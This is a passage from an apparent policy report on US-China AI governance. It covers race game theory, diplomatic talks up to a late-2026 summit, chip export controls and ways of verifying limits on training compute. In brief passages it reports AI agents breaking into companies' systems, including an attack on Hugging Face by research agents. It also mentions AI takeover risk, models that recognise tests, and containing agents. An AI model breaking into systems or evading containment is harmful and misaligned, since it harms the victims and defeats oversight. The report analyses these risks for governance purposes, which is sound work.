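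This approach's one large advantage over every AI agreement so far is that general international law already binds both the United States and China. It is much weaker on the other tests. It sets no limit on what anyone may build, and Australia could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without American consent. The usual remedies, such as an apology or compensation, also come after the harm. They might make governments more careful about break-ins, but they would not give anyone the right to inspect a model in training.

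## Why have the United States and China not agreed on limits?

A right to inspect models in training would matter most in the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers work. Neither government has offered such a right or accepted a limit on what its companies may build. The usual explanation, which is partly right, is that they are in a race where both would be safer if both slowed down, but neither dares to go first. The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous the race is, and the one in front thinks it can win.

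### A race between two states

A simple game shows why the size of the danger matters. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gets 4. Racing also creates some chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, which would subtract 100 from each state's total no matter who caused it.

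Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each state, and its chance is 2% when one state races and 4% when both do. Each state's expected loss is then 2 with one racer and 4 with two. If its rival holds back, a state can expect 10 − 2 = 8 from racing, against 6 from holding back. If its rival races, it can expect 4 − 4 = 0 from racing, against 0 − 2 = −2 from holding back. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better for each whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 0 when they could have had 6.

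Now suppose the chances are 10% if one state races and 12% if both do. Racing alone is worth only 10 − 10 = 0, so a state whose rival holds back does better to hold back too. But if the rival races, the state still does better to race, because racing is worth 4 − 12 = −8 and holding back is worth 0 − 10 = −10.

| What states A and B do | Payoffs before counting catastrophe (A, B) | Expected payoffs at 2% and 4% | Expected payoffs at 10% and 12% |
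|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A races, B holds back | 10, 0 | 8, −2 | 0, −10 |
| Both race | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | −8, −8 |

At the higher risk, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so this becomes an assurance problem. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 6*q* − 10(1 − *q*) and racing is worth −8(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above one in four, so in this example a state can have good reason to hold back even if it isn't sure its rival will.

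The dilemma becomes an assurance problem when a single racer creates a 4% chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss then cancels the 4 extra points from racing alone. Once a rival is already racing, though, the total risk hardly matters. Joining in gains a government 4 points and adds two percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 2 points. A government could therefore think catastrophe quite likely and still race, because most of the danger would exist anyway.

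### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Suppose state A believes the chances are 10% and 12%, while state B believes they are 2% and 4%. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because racing gives it −8 and holding back gives it −10. By A's estimates, each state has then lost 14 points. Sending inspectors would not help A, because they would only confirm that B was racing. A has to persuade B that the danger is greater than B thinks, or penalize B for racing. In this example, any penalty above 2 points would make B keep an agreement.

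B should sign an agreement with such a penalty if it expects both states to race otherwise, because it would get 6 instead of 0. If B thinks A cannot keep up, it should refuse, because it would get 8 from racing alone. American officials often talk as if the United States were in B's position and expected to win.

Governments do not publish their estimates of these probabilities, but opinions differ. Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI is "almost completely good", with some "bad elements". Two months earlier, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Each government's view of what the other believes also matters, because two governments that both privately feared AI would still race if each thought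 the other did not.

### Why racers cut corners

Racing can make AI more dangerous because safety work takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team gets a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

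A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is how much it minds that rival winning. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In that extreme case, if abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, two teams will each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams will each choose 1/5, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. A team benefits from its own caution only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals, but cutting corners still improves its chances just as much. If enmity is low and teams know their own ability, however, an extra team can slightly reduce the danger, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can take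 more precautions and still win.

More surprisingly, with two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own ability or both teams' abilities. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When abilities are public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, so with a lead of 0.1 it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

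An American official could cite this as a reason to stay well ahead of China, since a big lead gives the leader time to be careful. The leader in the model uses its lead this way because it knows exactly how large the risk is. A real leader that thought the risk was small might use its lead for something else.

The finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's ability. It is not an argument against inspections, because the model does not include any way to learn whether a rival is keeping a promise about safety. But an inspector would probably learn something about a country's ability as well as whether it is keeping its promises, so a government might reasonably worry about what an inspection would reveal.

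Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also omits other features that matter for diplomacy. Its teams all agree about the risk, and they cannot negotiate, punish one another, copy a rival's work or choose not to race. It also assumes that the first AI decides the outcome, whereas in 2026 several companies in both countries were selling AI models of similar ability. The paper explains how a race without an agreement could go wrong, but not whether the competitors could reach an agreement.

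### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold another round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi Jinping did agree when they met in Peru that November that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either country, and they set up no way to verify compliance. Still, the two countries had named something that AI must not do, which the summit declarations had avoided.

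Progress under Trump was slow at first. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi listed AI as a possible area for cooperation alongside money laundering and infectious diseases, according to Fortune (2025). Specialists disagreed about Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed less confidence in the value of the new channels for consultation.

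On 20 September in Manhattan, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Beijing did not immediately accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) listed out-of-control agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to find common ground.

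A near miss may have helped prompt Bessent's proposal. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped it. CNN published the story two days before Bessent made his proposal, but neither government has connected the two events, so the timing may be a coincidence.

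Trump and Xi accepted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement, however, still called it AI.

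This was the first standing arrangement on AI between the two states that matter most. But it sets no limit on AI, creates no legal duty and provides no checks or penalties. The statements do not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Huxiu describes a dispute over who decides whether an incident threatens national security, with China objecting to any threshold that Washington sets alone.

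A channel between the two governments also works only if they use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. And the American government could not warn China about a break-in that an American company had kept secret.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Each side had fairly specific hopes for November. Bessent expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an outlet linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It sets out three aims:

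- agree which AI risks count as major and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control
- settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not
- bring more countries into the discussion

The second aim would be a step towards a real agreement, because it would attach consequences to a failure to report.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gave two versions of the rule in the same interview: that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is looser and would let a drone choose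 its own targets in a small skirmish.

Even the looser version goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The details matter because, in the case of the cargo ship, people took part in the decision throughout and still launched aircraft based on a chatbot's mistake before one of them caught it. The rule also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not restrict a company training a dangerous model.

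It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI. But his account afterwards, as AsiaOne reports it, mentions no meeting of officials on AI, no joint text and no progress on the incident channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The leaders' conversation may have replaced that round, or officials may have met and had nothing to announce.

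BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports more hopefully that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and does not specify the guardrails, so they may just be the military understanding. That understanding, which Bessent described, is the only result attributed to a named official.

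### How chip controls get in the way

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Successive administrations have tightened and loosened the rules several times. In late 2026 the best chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Washington tightened the rules again three days before Trump and Xi met.

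These controls make an agreement harder because relaxing them is the concession China would most like, and the United States has refused to discuss them. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not on the agenda in September. Keeping them out probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel. But the most practical limits on frontier AI are limits on computing power, and negotiators could hardly discuss how many chips each side may use for training while refusing to discuss how many China may buy.

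The controls also give China reason to suspect that any American safety proposal is an attempt to hold it back. The suspicion has some basis, since Bessent combines his call for cooperation on risk with an argument for keeping the American lead. American officials are suspicious of China too. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Huxiu reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent made his offer.

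In the two-state game, chip controls are an attempt to make the United States the only serious competitor in the race. At the lower risk, this makes sense for the United States, because racing alone has a payoff of 8 and an agreement has a payoff of only 6. At the higher risk, the payoff from racing alone is 0. The case for relying on chip controls instead of an agreement therefore depends on believing that the danger is small.

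It also depends on the controls working. Chinese commentators mostly think that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent has observed that Chinese companies are ordering few H200s as they develop their own chips, though he thinks they are "probably many years behind". If he is right about that, the United States still has something valuable to trade, but the offer would be worth less each year as Chinese chips improved.

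Supporters of the controls can reply that the controls might help an agreement in the long run. Any verification system would require knowing where the chips are, which is easier as long as a few American-aligned companies make nearly all the best ones. China would be much harder to monitor if it had built a separate chip industry.

### The reasons each government gives

Trump's main reason for refusing limits is that the United States is ahead and should stay there. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News. When he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

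The administration also objects to regulation itself, but it is unclear how broadly. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes Trump in Shenzhen as opposing "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Someone who opposes only globalist regulation might still accept a deal with one other country outside the UN, which someone who opposes all robust regulation would reject. His administration's record fits the narrower objection slightly better, because it has rejected global governance of AI but made two limited arrangements with China.

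China has not publicly refused a limit on frontier AI, partly because the United States has not publicly proposed one. Xi said in Washington that AI should always be "under human control", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he repeated this in Shenzhen. Chinese officials object mainly to the terms on which others would set the rules. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries in November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles and called AI the common wealth of humanity, according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

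China may also be reluctant to accept limits that would keep it behind the United States. It seldom gives this reason when discussing AI, but it often makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. It has long declined to join the United States and Russia in arms reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so if both countries froze their stocks of chips, China would be agreeing to stay behind. An equal cap on the size of any single training run would suit China better because American companies would reach it first, but the United States would like it less for the same reason.

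The United States and China might not accept the same limit even if they agreed about the danger. The game leaves out this difficulty because it gives both states identical payoffs.

### Is there really a race?

Some critics think talk of a race does more harm than the rivalry itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could lead developers to cut corners on safety even if nobody was racing. China's public priorities give this view some support. In Shenzhen, Xi called for wider use of AI and for industries to upgrade with it, and did not describe a contest to build superintelligence. If Chinese companies rely on distilling American models, as Washington alleges, an American slowdown would slow them too.

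Chinese developers are clearly trying to catch up with American ones, whatever their government's priorities are. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that top Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15% early in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Part of this change may be an illusion, because the gap in test scores shrinks when the best models already answer nearly every question correctly. In the game-theory model, a state that thinks the risk is low will also race even if its rival does not.

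The pressure to race can be resisted, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed some of his company's work and wrote that competitive pressure does not "justify recklessness". Both acted without any promise from China. But neither company stopped, and a company takes much less risk by slowing down for a few weeks than a country does by slowing down for years.

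A more moderate group accepts that the rivalry is real but thinks the two countries could still make a narrow deal. At a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2026, Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and building from there. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, test models that recognise tests, and build sealed environments that actually contain them. Neither proposal would require either country to slow down.

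The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Americans would likewise be safer if Chinese laboratories copied American methods of containing AI agents, such as ways to keep them off the internet. Tests of AI hacking ability, which Washington classifies, would be much riskier to share.

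James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need, and he preferred to start with standards and guidelines. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each puts on AI for competition makes it very hard for them to act together.

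The moderates' case is the strongest of these, because the two governments have already done some of what the moderates recommend. But technical exchanges would not solve the problem in the game, because they would make each country a little more careful without giving either a reason to stop racing. They might contribute most to a later limit by bringing the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together, since one country that thinks the risk is small can keep both racing.

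Chan and Sheehan hoped the November exchange would produce a regular, structured dialogue and a working way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents. Chan thought both were feasible, but Bessent announced neither after Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

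## Could one government check that another was keeping an agreement?

A government that will hold back only if its rival does needs a way to check that the rival is keeping its promises, and at present it could check only a few kinds of promise. It could probably find out whether a rival had built a giant data centre, but not what the chips inside were computing. Two large studies from 2025 concluded that a serious effort could change this within a few years. Meanwhile, training is getting cheaper, which makes a secret project easier to hide.

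### Why most schemes count chips

Building a frontier model takes algorithms, data, skilled people, electricity and a very large number of advanced chips. Algorithms and data are files that anyone can copy in minutes. Heavy electricity use is hard to hide, but electricity has many other uses. Advanced AI chips are physical objects with few other uses, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

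Developers also need data centres to house the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of measurement. The biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build.

Counting chips is only the first step in verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into four questions: whether the chips did the work their owner declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared data centres also did undeclared work, and whether the country has data centres it never declared. A country that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is roughly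 as good as its weakest check.

### What each method could show

A chip register would record every advanced chip's owner and location, starting at the factory. This is fairly easy for new chips but harder for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing which companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If someone gathered a tenth of these in one place, and each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, they could finish a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days.

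Cloud companies could also record who rents their chips, much as banks identify their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this would miss a developer that owns its chips, since it doesn't go through a cloud company.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this method for enforcing American export controls, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that location checks have significant shortcomings. Even a perfect location check would not show whether a chip in a declared data centre was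 doing forbidden work.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, look for hidden rooms, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that a machine had no power. But they couldn't tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors would need records of the computing work. A developer could save copies of its model at regular points during training, along with the data and code. It would then hand over a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, which would let inspectors detect later changes to those files but wouldn't reveal their contents. Later, inspectors could pick stretches of the training at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and check the results against the saved copies. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false stretch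 about 95% of the time.

A determined cheat might invent records that pass this test, or keep honest records of one project while hiding another. Baker and colleagues therefore propose adding devices outside the chips. Power meters could show whether a data centre had done more work than its owner declared, and network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips.

Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. Big data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records have similar limits, because smelters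 and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. If a state hid a site, for instance underground, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection.

People could report what the instruments miss. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, and Baker and colleagues note that these lists omit many others, such as the builders of data centres. Whistleblowers could reveal any kind of breach, particularly if they could meet inspectors regularly and in private. But a state could give the work to a small, loyal team, and would be unlikely to welcome its citizens passing secrets to a rival. Whistleblowing will also become less effective as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know what the research involves. Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the other state's permission,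 though they may not be able to show anyone else how they found it.

Combining several methods helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a breach would together catch it 87.5% of the time. But three ways of checking a declared data centre would not help find a hidden one.

### What is ready now

Governments already have satellites, spies, inspectors and procedures for interviewing witnesses. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes are ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a secretive state. The technical checks on computing work are much less mature, and a state could probably get around them until researchers solve several open problems.

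One approach is to build the checks into the chips. Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But in 2024 Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's versions of this kind of security technology, and owners often cannot fix a flaw in a chip once it has been made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

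Separate devices such as network taps avoid some of these problems, because both governments could examine a simple device and add it to existing machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), suggests that a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that precise checks might require making and fitting a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

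Harack and colleagues concluded that in 2025 governments could not verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but that they could after five years of serious effort. There is little sign that this effort has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with American, Chinese and European authors, still called for more research and testing to find arrangements that both sides could accept. It is encouraging that American and Chinese researchers are writing such papers together, but no government has yet agreed to install anything.

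### How thresholds age

A limit on training compute becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take one eighty-first as much after four years, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The threefold yearly rate may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the same model. The last column shows how long the training would take on 100 H100s in a shipping container, which is almost eight years at the start.

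| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | FLOP needed after four years | Time on 100 H100s after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 weeks |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> | 7 hours |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 40 seconds |

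The last row is absurd, which is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could continue for four years. The estimates are also shaky. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a median of about tenfold, using a method it describes as "quite unreliable".

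A cheat with few chips may also do worse than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern holds, small runs gain less, and a cap on large runs would itself slow progress. But the experiments were tiny by the standards of frontier AI, so they don't establish that the pattern holds at that scale.

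Even at threefold, a treaty with a fixed threshold would be out of date within a few years. Its members could let a technical body lower the threshold regularly, but they would then have many more places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The members could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett (2026) thinks they would have to do so to hold AI back for more than a few months. His paper, *The Closing Window*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to frontier development. He suggests regularly interviewing leading researchers, who are still few enough to keep track of. This would severely restrict scientific freedom, and it would fail once AI systems could do the research themselves.

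Monitoring an agreement also becomes more expensive as countries add chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, but two years into the pause it would need less than six. Because the leader would get less warning, both countries must spend more on monitoring, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to start it if monitoring cost twice as much.

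Gan's figures in months depend on invented values, so they are not a reliable basis for planning. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited the number of chips.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. That is a sensible aim for most kinds of misuse, but it is less reassuring for AI takeover, because nobody knows whether defences against a much more capable AI system are possible.

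### Gains after training

A developer can improve a finished model by training it further on difficult problems, giving it better tools or letting it work for longer on each task. A limit on the original training run would not cover any of these improvements.

Negotiators could count training after the main run towards the same total or set a separate limit for it. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared gives a numerical cap for it. Longer working time is harder to limit, but Barnett argues that if a model needs a great deal of it to become dangerous, it will probably need a large data centre that inspectors already watch. Watching data centres works better against thousands of agents than against a single very capable one on a few chips.

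### Models that stay inside companies

Monitoring hardware would also cover models that pre-release testing misses, such as the research models behind the attack on Hugging Face, because a chip uses the same power whether or not the model it runs is for sale.

But power meters at OpenAI would not have revealed the attack. The agents were running on declared chips during an authorised test, and only their behaviour was forbidden. Inspectors would have had to test the model or read a sample of its output to detect that. This is possible in principle but far more intrusive. Power meters could also miss a small project. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, and Baker and colleagues concede that the power used by so few chips could fall within a meter's margin of error.

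### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so unless developers stop publishing weights, any dangerous ability that frontier models have will likely soon be available to everyone. A leading open model's weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Publishing a capable model makes an agreement harder to enforce. Inspectors no longer have a single company or data centre to check, because a small cluster is enough to run a copy. Someone breaking the agreement can also train the published model further, which takes much less compute than starting from nothing and could stay well below a threshold written for complete training runs.

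The main reply is that open models are also trained in large data centres, so governments could stop the next one before anyone published it. They would not have to track down the older ones. Barnett's scheme would let people keep using existing models, which he thinks are not yet catastrophically dangerous.

That answer works well only if governments act before someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe. Even if a company kept such a model private and later promised to delete it, nobody could verify that no copy remained, because ordinary training creates many copies on many machines. Barnett admits that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. Closed models were already breaking into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, so open models will probably be able to do the same soon.

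### Inspection and secrecy

The information that would prove a country's compliance is often what it most wants to hide. An American inspector could count Soviet missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who checks how a company trained a model may see its weights and methods, which are the company's main assets. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have AI chips, and they are even less willing to let foreign inspectors in.

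Governments have overcome such fears before. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. They also told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have made the bases easier to target.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. A developer would send its encrypted records there, programs approved by both sides would check them, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would leave the building. In theory, neither government would learn anything else. Nobody has built such a data centre, however. The two governments would have to agree on where to put it, and each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the chips.

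Simpler measures would reduce the conflict without removing it. Governments could keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. They could also switch off the chips they did not want anyone to examine and let inspectors confirm the power was off. This would reveal almost nothing, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

A treaty with an unlimited exemption for military sites would not really limit training, because an exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in about a month. A small exemption might be tolerable if both sides could confirm its size.

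### Which promises could governments check today?

| Promise | Could a rival check it today? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more giant data centres | Mostly | Satellite images usually reveal them, and construction takes about two years |
| Keep a declared data centre switched off | Yes, if inspectors may enter | They can confirm that the machines have no power |
| Publish no new model weights | Yes for public release, no for private sharing | Public release is visible to everyone |
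| Report serious AI incidents | Partly | Victims or whistleblowers may reveal what a government leaves out |
| Train no model above a compute threshold | Not reliably | Technical checks on computing work need years of development |
| Run no hidden cluster of 1,000 chips | No | It looks like many other buildings |
| Delete a dangerous model | No | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Keep people in command of military AI | Barely | Weapons are mobile and secret |

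The promises that governments could check today mostly concern buildings and public acts. An agreement limited to these would slow the growth of computing power and might build some trust, but developers could still train a dangerous model in existing data centres. Of the promises that governments can't yet check, a limit on training is the most important and the one that research could most plausibly make checkable.

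The United States and China have so far chosen one of the subjects in the table that are hardest to verify. The rule that Bessent announced after Shenzhen covers human involvement in military decisions. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of work.

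## What else stands in the way, and would a crisis change it?

Better ways of checking an agreement will not help if governments are too weak or too divided to make one. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, name four barriers: rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, companies with far more money and expertise than their regulators, and a lack of facts that all sides accept. They think rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis. Their paper came out in March 2026, a few months before AI agents began breaking into real companies, and those break-ins have already partly tested their argument.

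### Institutions with little power

The UN generally cannot override its members' wishes on technology. It also works largely by consensus, so a reluctant government can weaken a text until it requires almost nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues add that spending cuts have reduced the UN's technical capacity, and that the United States has undermined international institutions by leaving several of them, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

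Two of their complaints are already dated. In March they described the diplomats who would have to negotiate an AI agreement as largely unaware of what AI meant for their work, but by September AI was a common subject at the General Assembly. They also thought the UN was too slow to keep up with AI. The UN still lacks power, but its scientific panel published findings on the Hugging Face attack within two months.

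Large summits have a similar weakness. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) correctly predicted that the New Delhi summit, where Indian officials expected a quarter of a million visitors, would not produce a meaningful agreement. It favours smaller meetings whose results can spread later. The Paris Call of November 2026 roughly fits this approach, though it still needs the support of the United States and China.

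### How companies outmatch governments

The financial gap has grown since March. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is about $84 million an hour, close to AISI's 2025 budget of about £66 million (very roughly $88 million).

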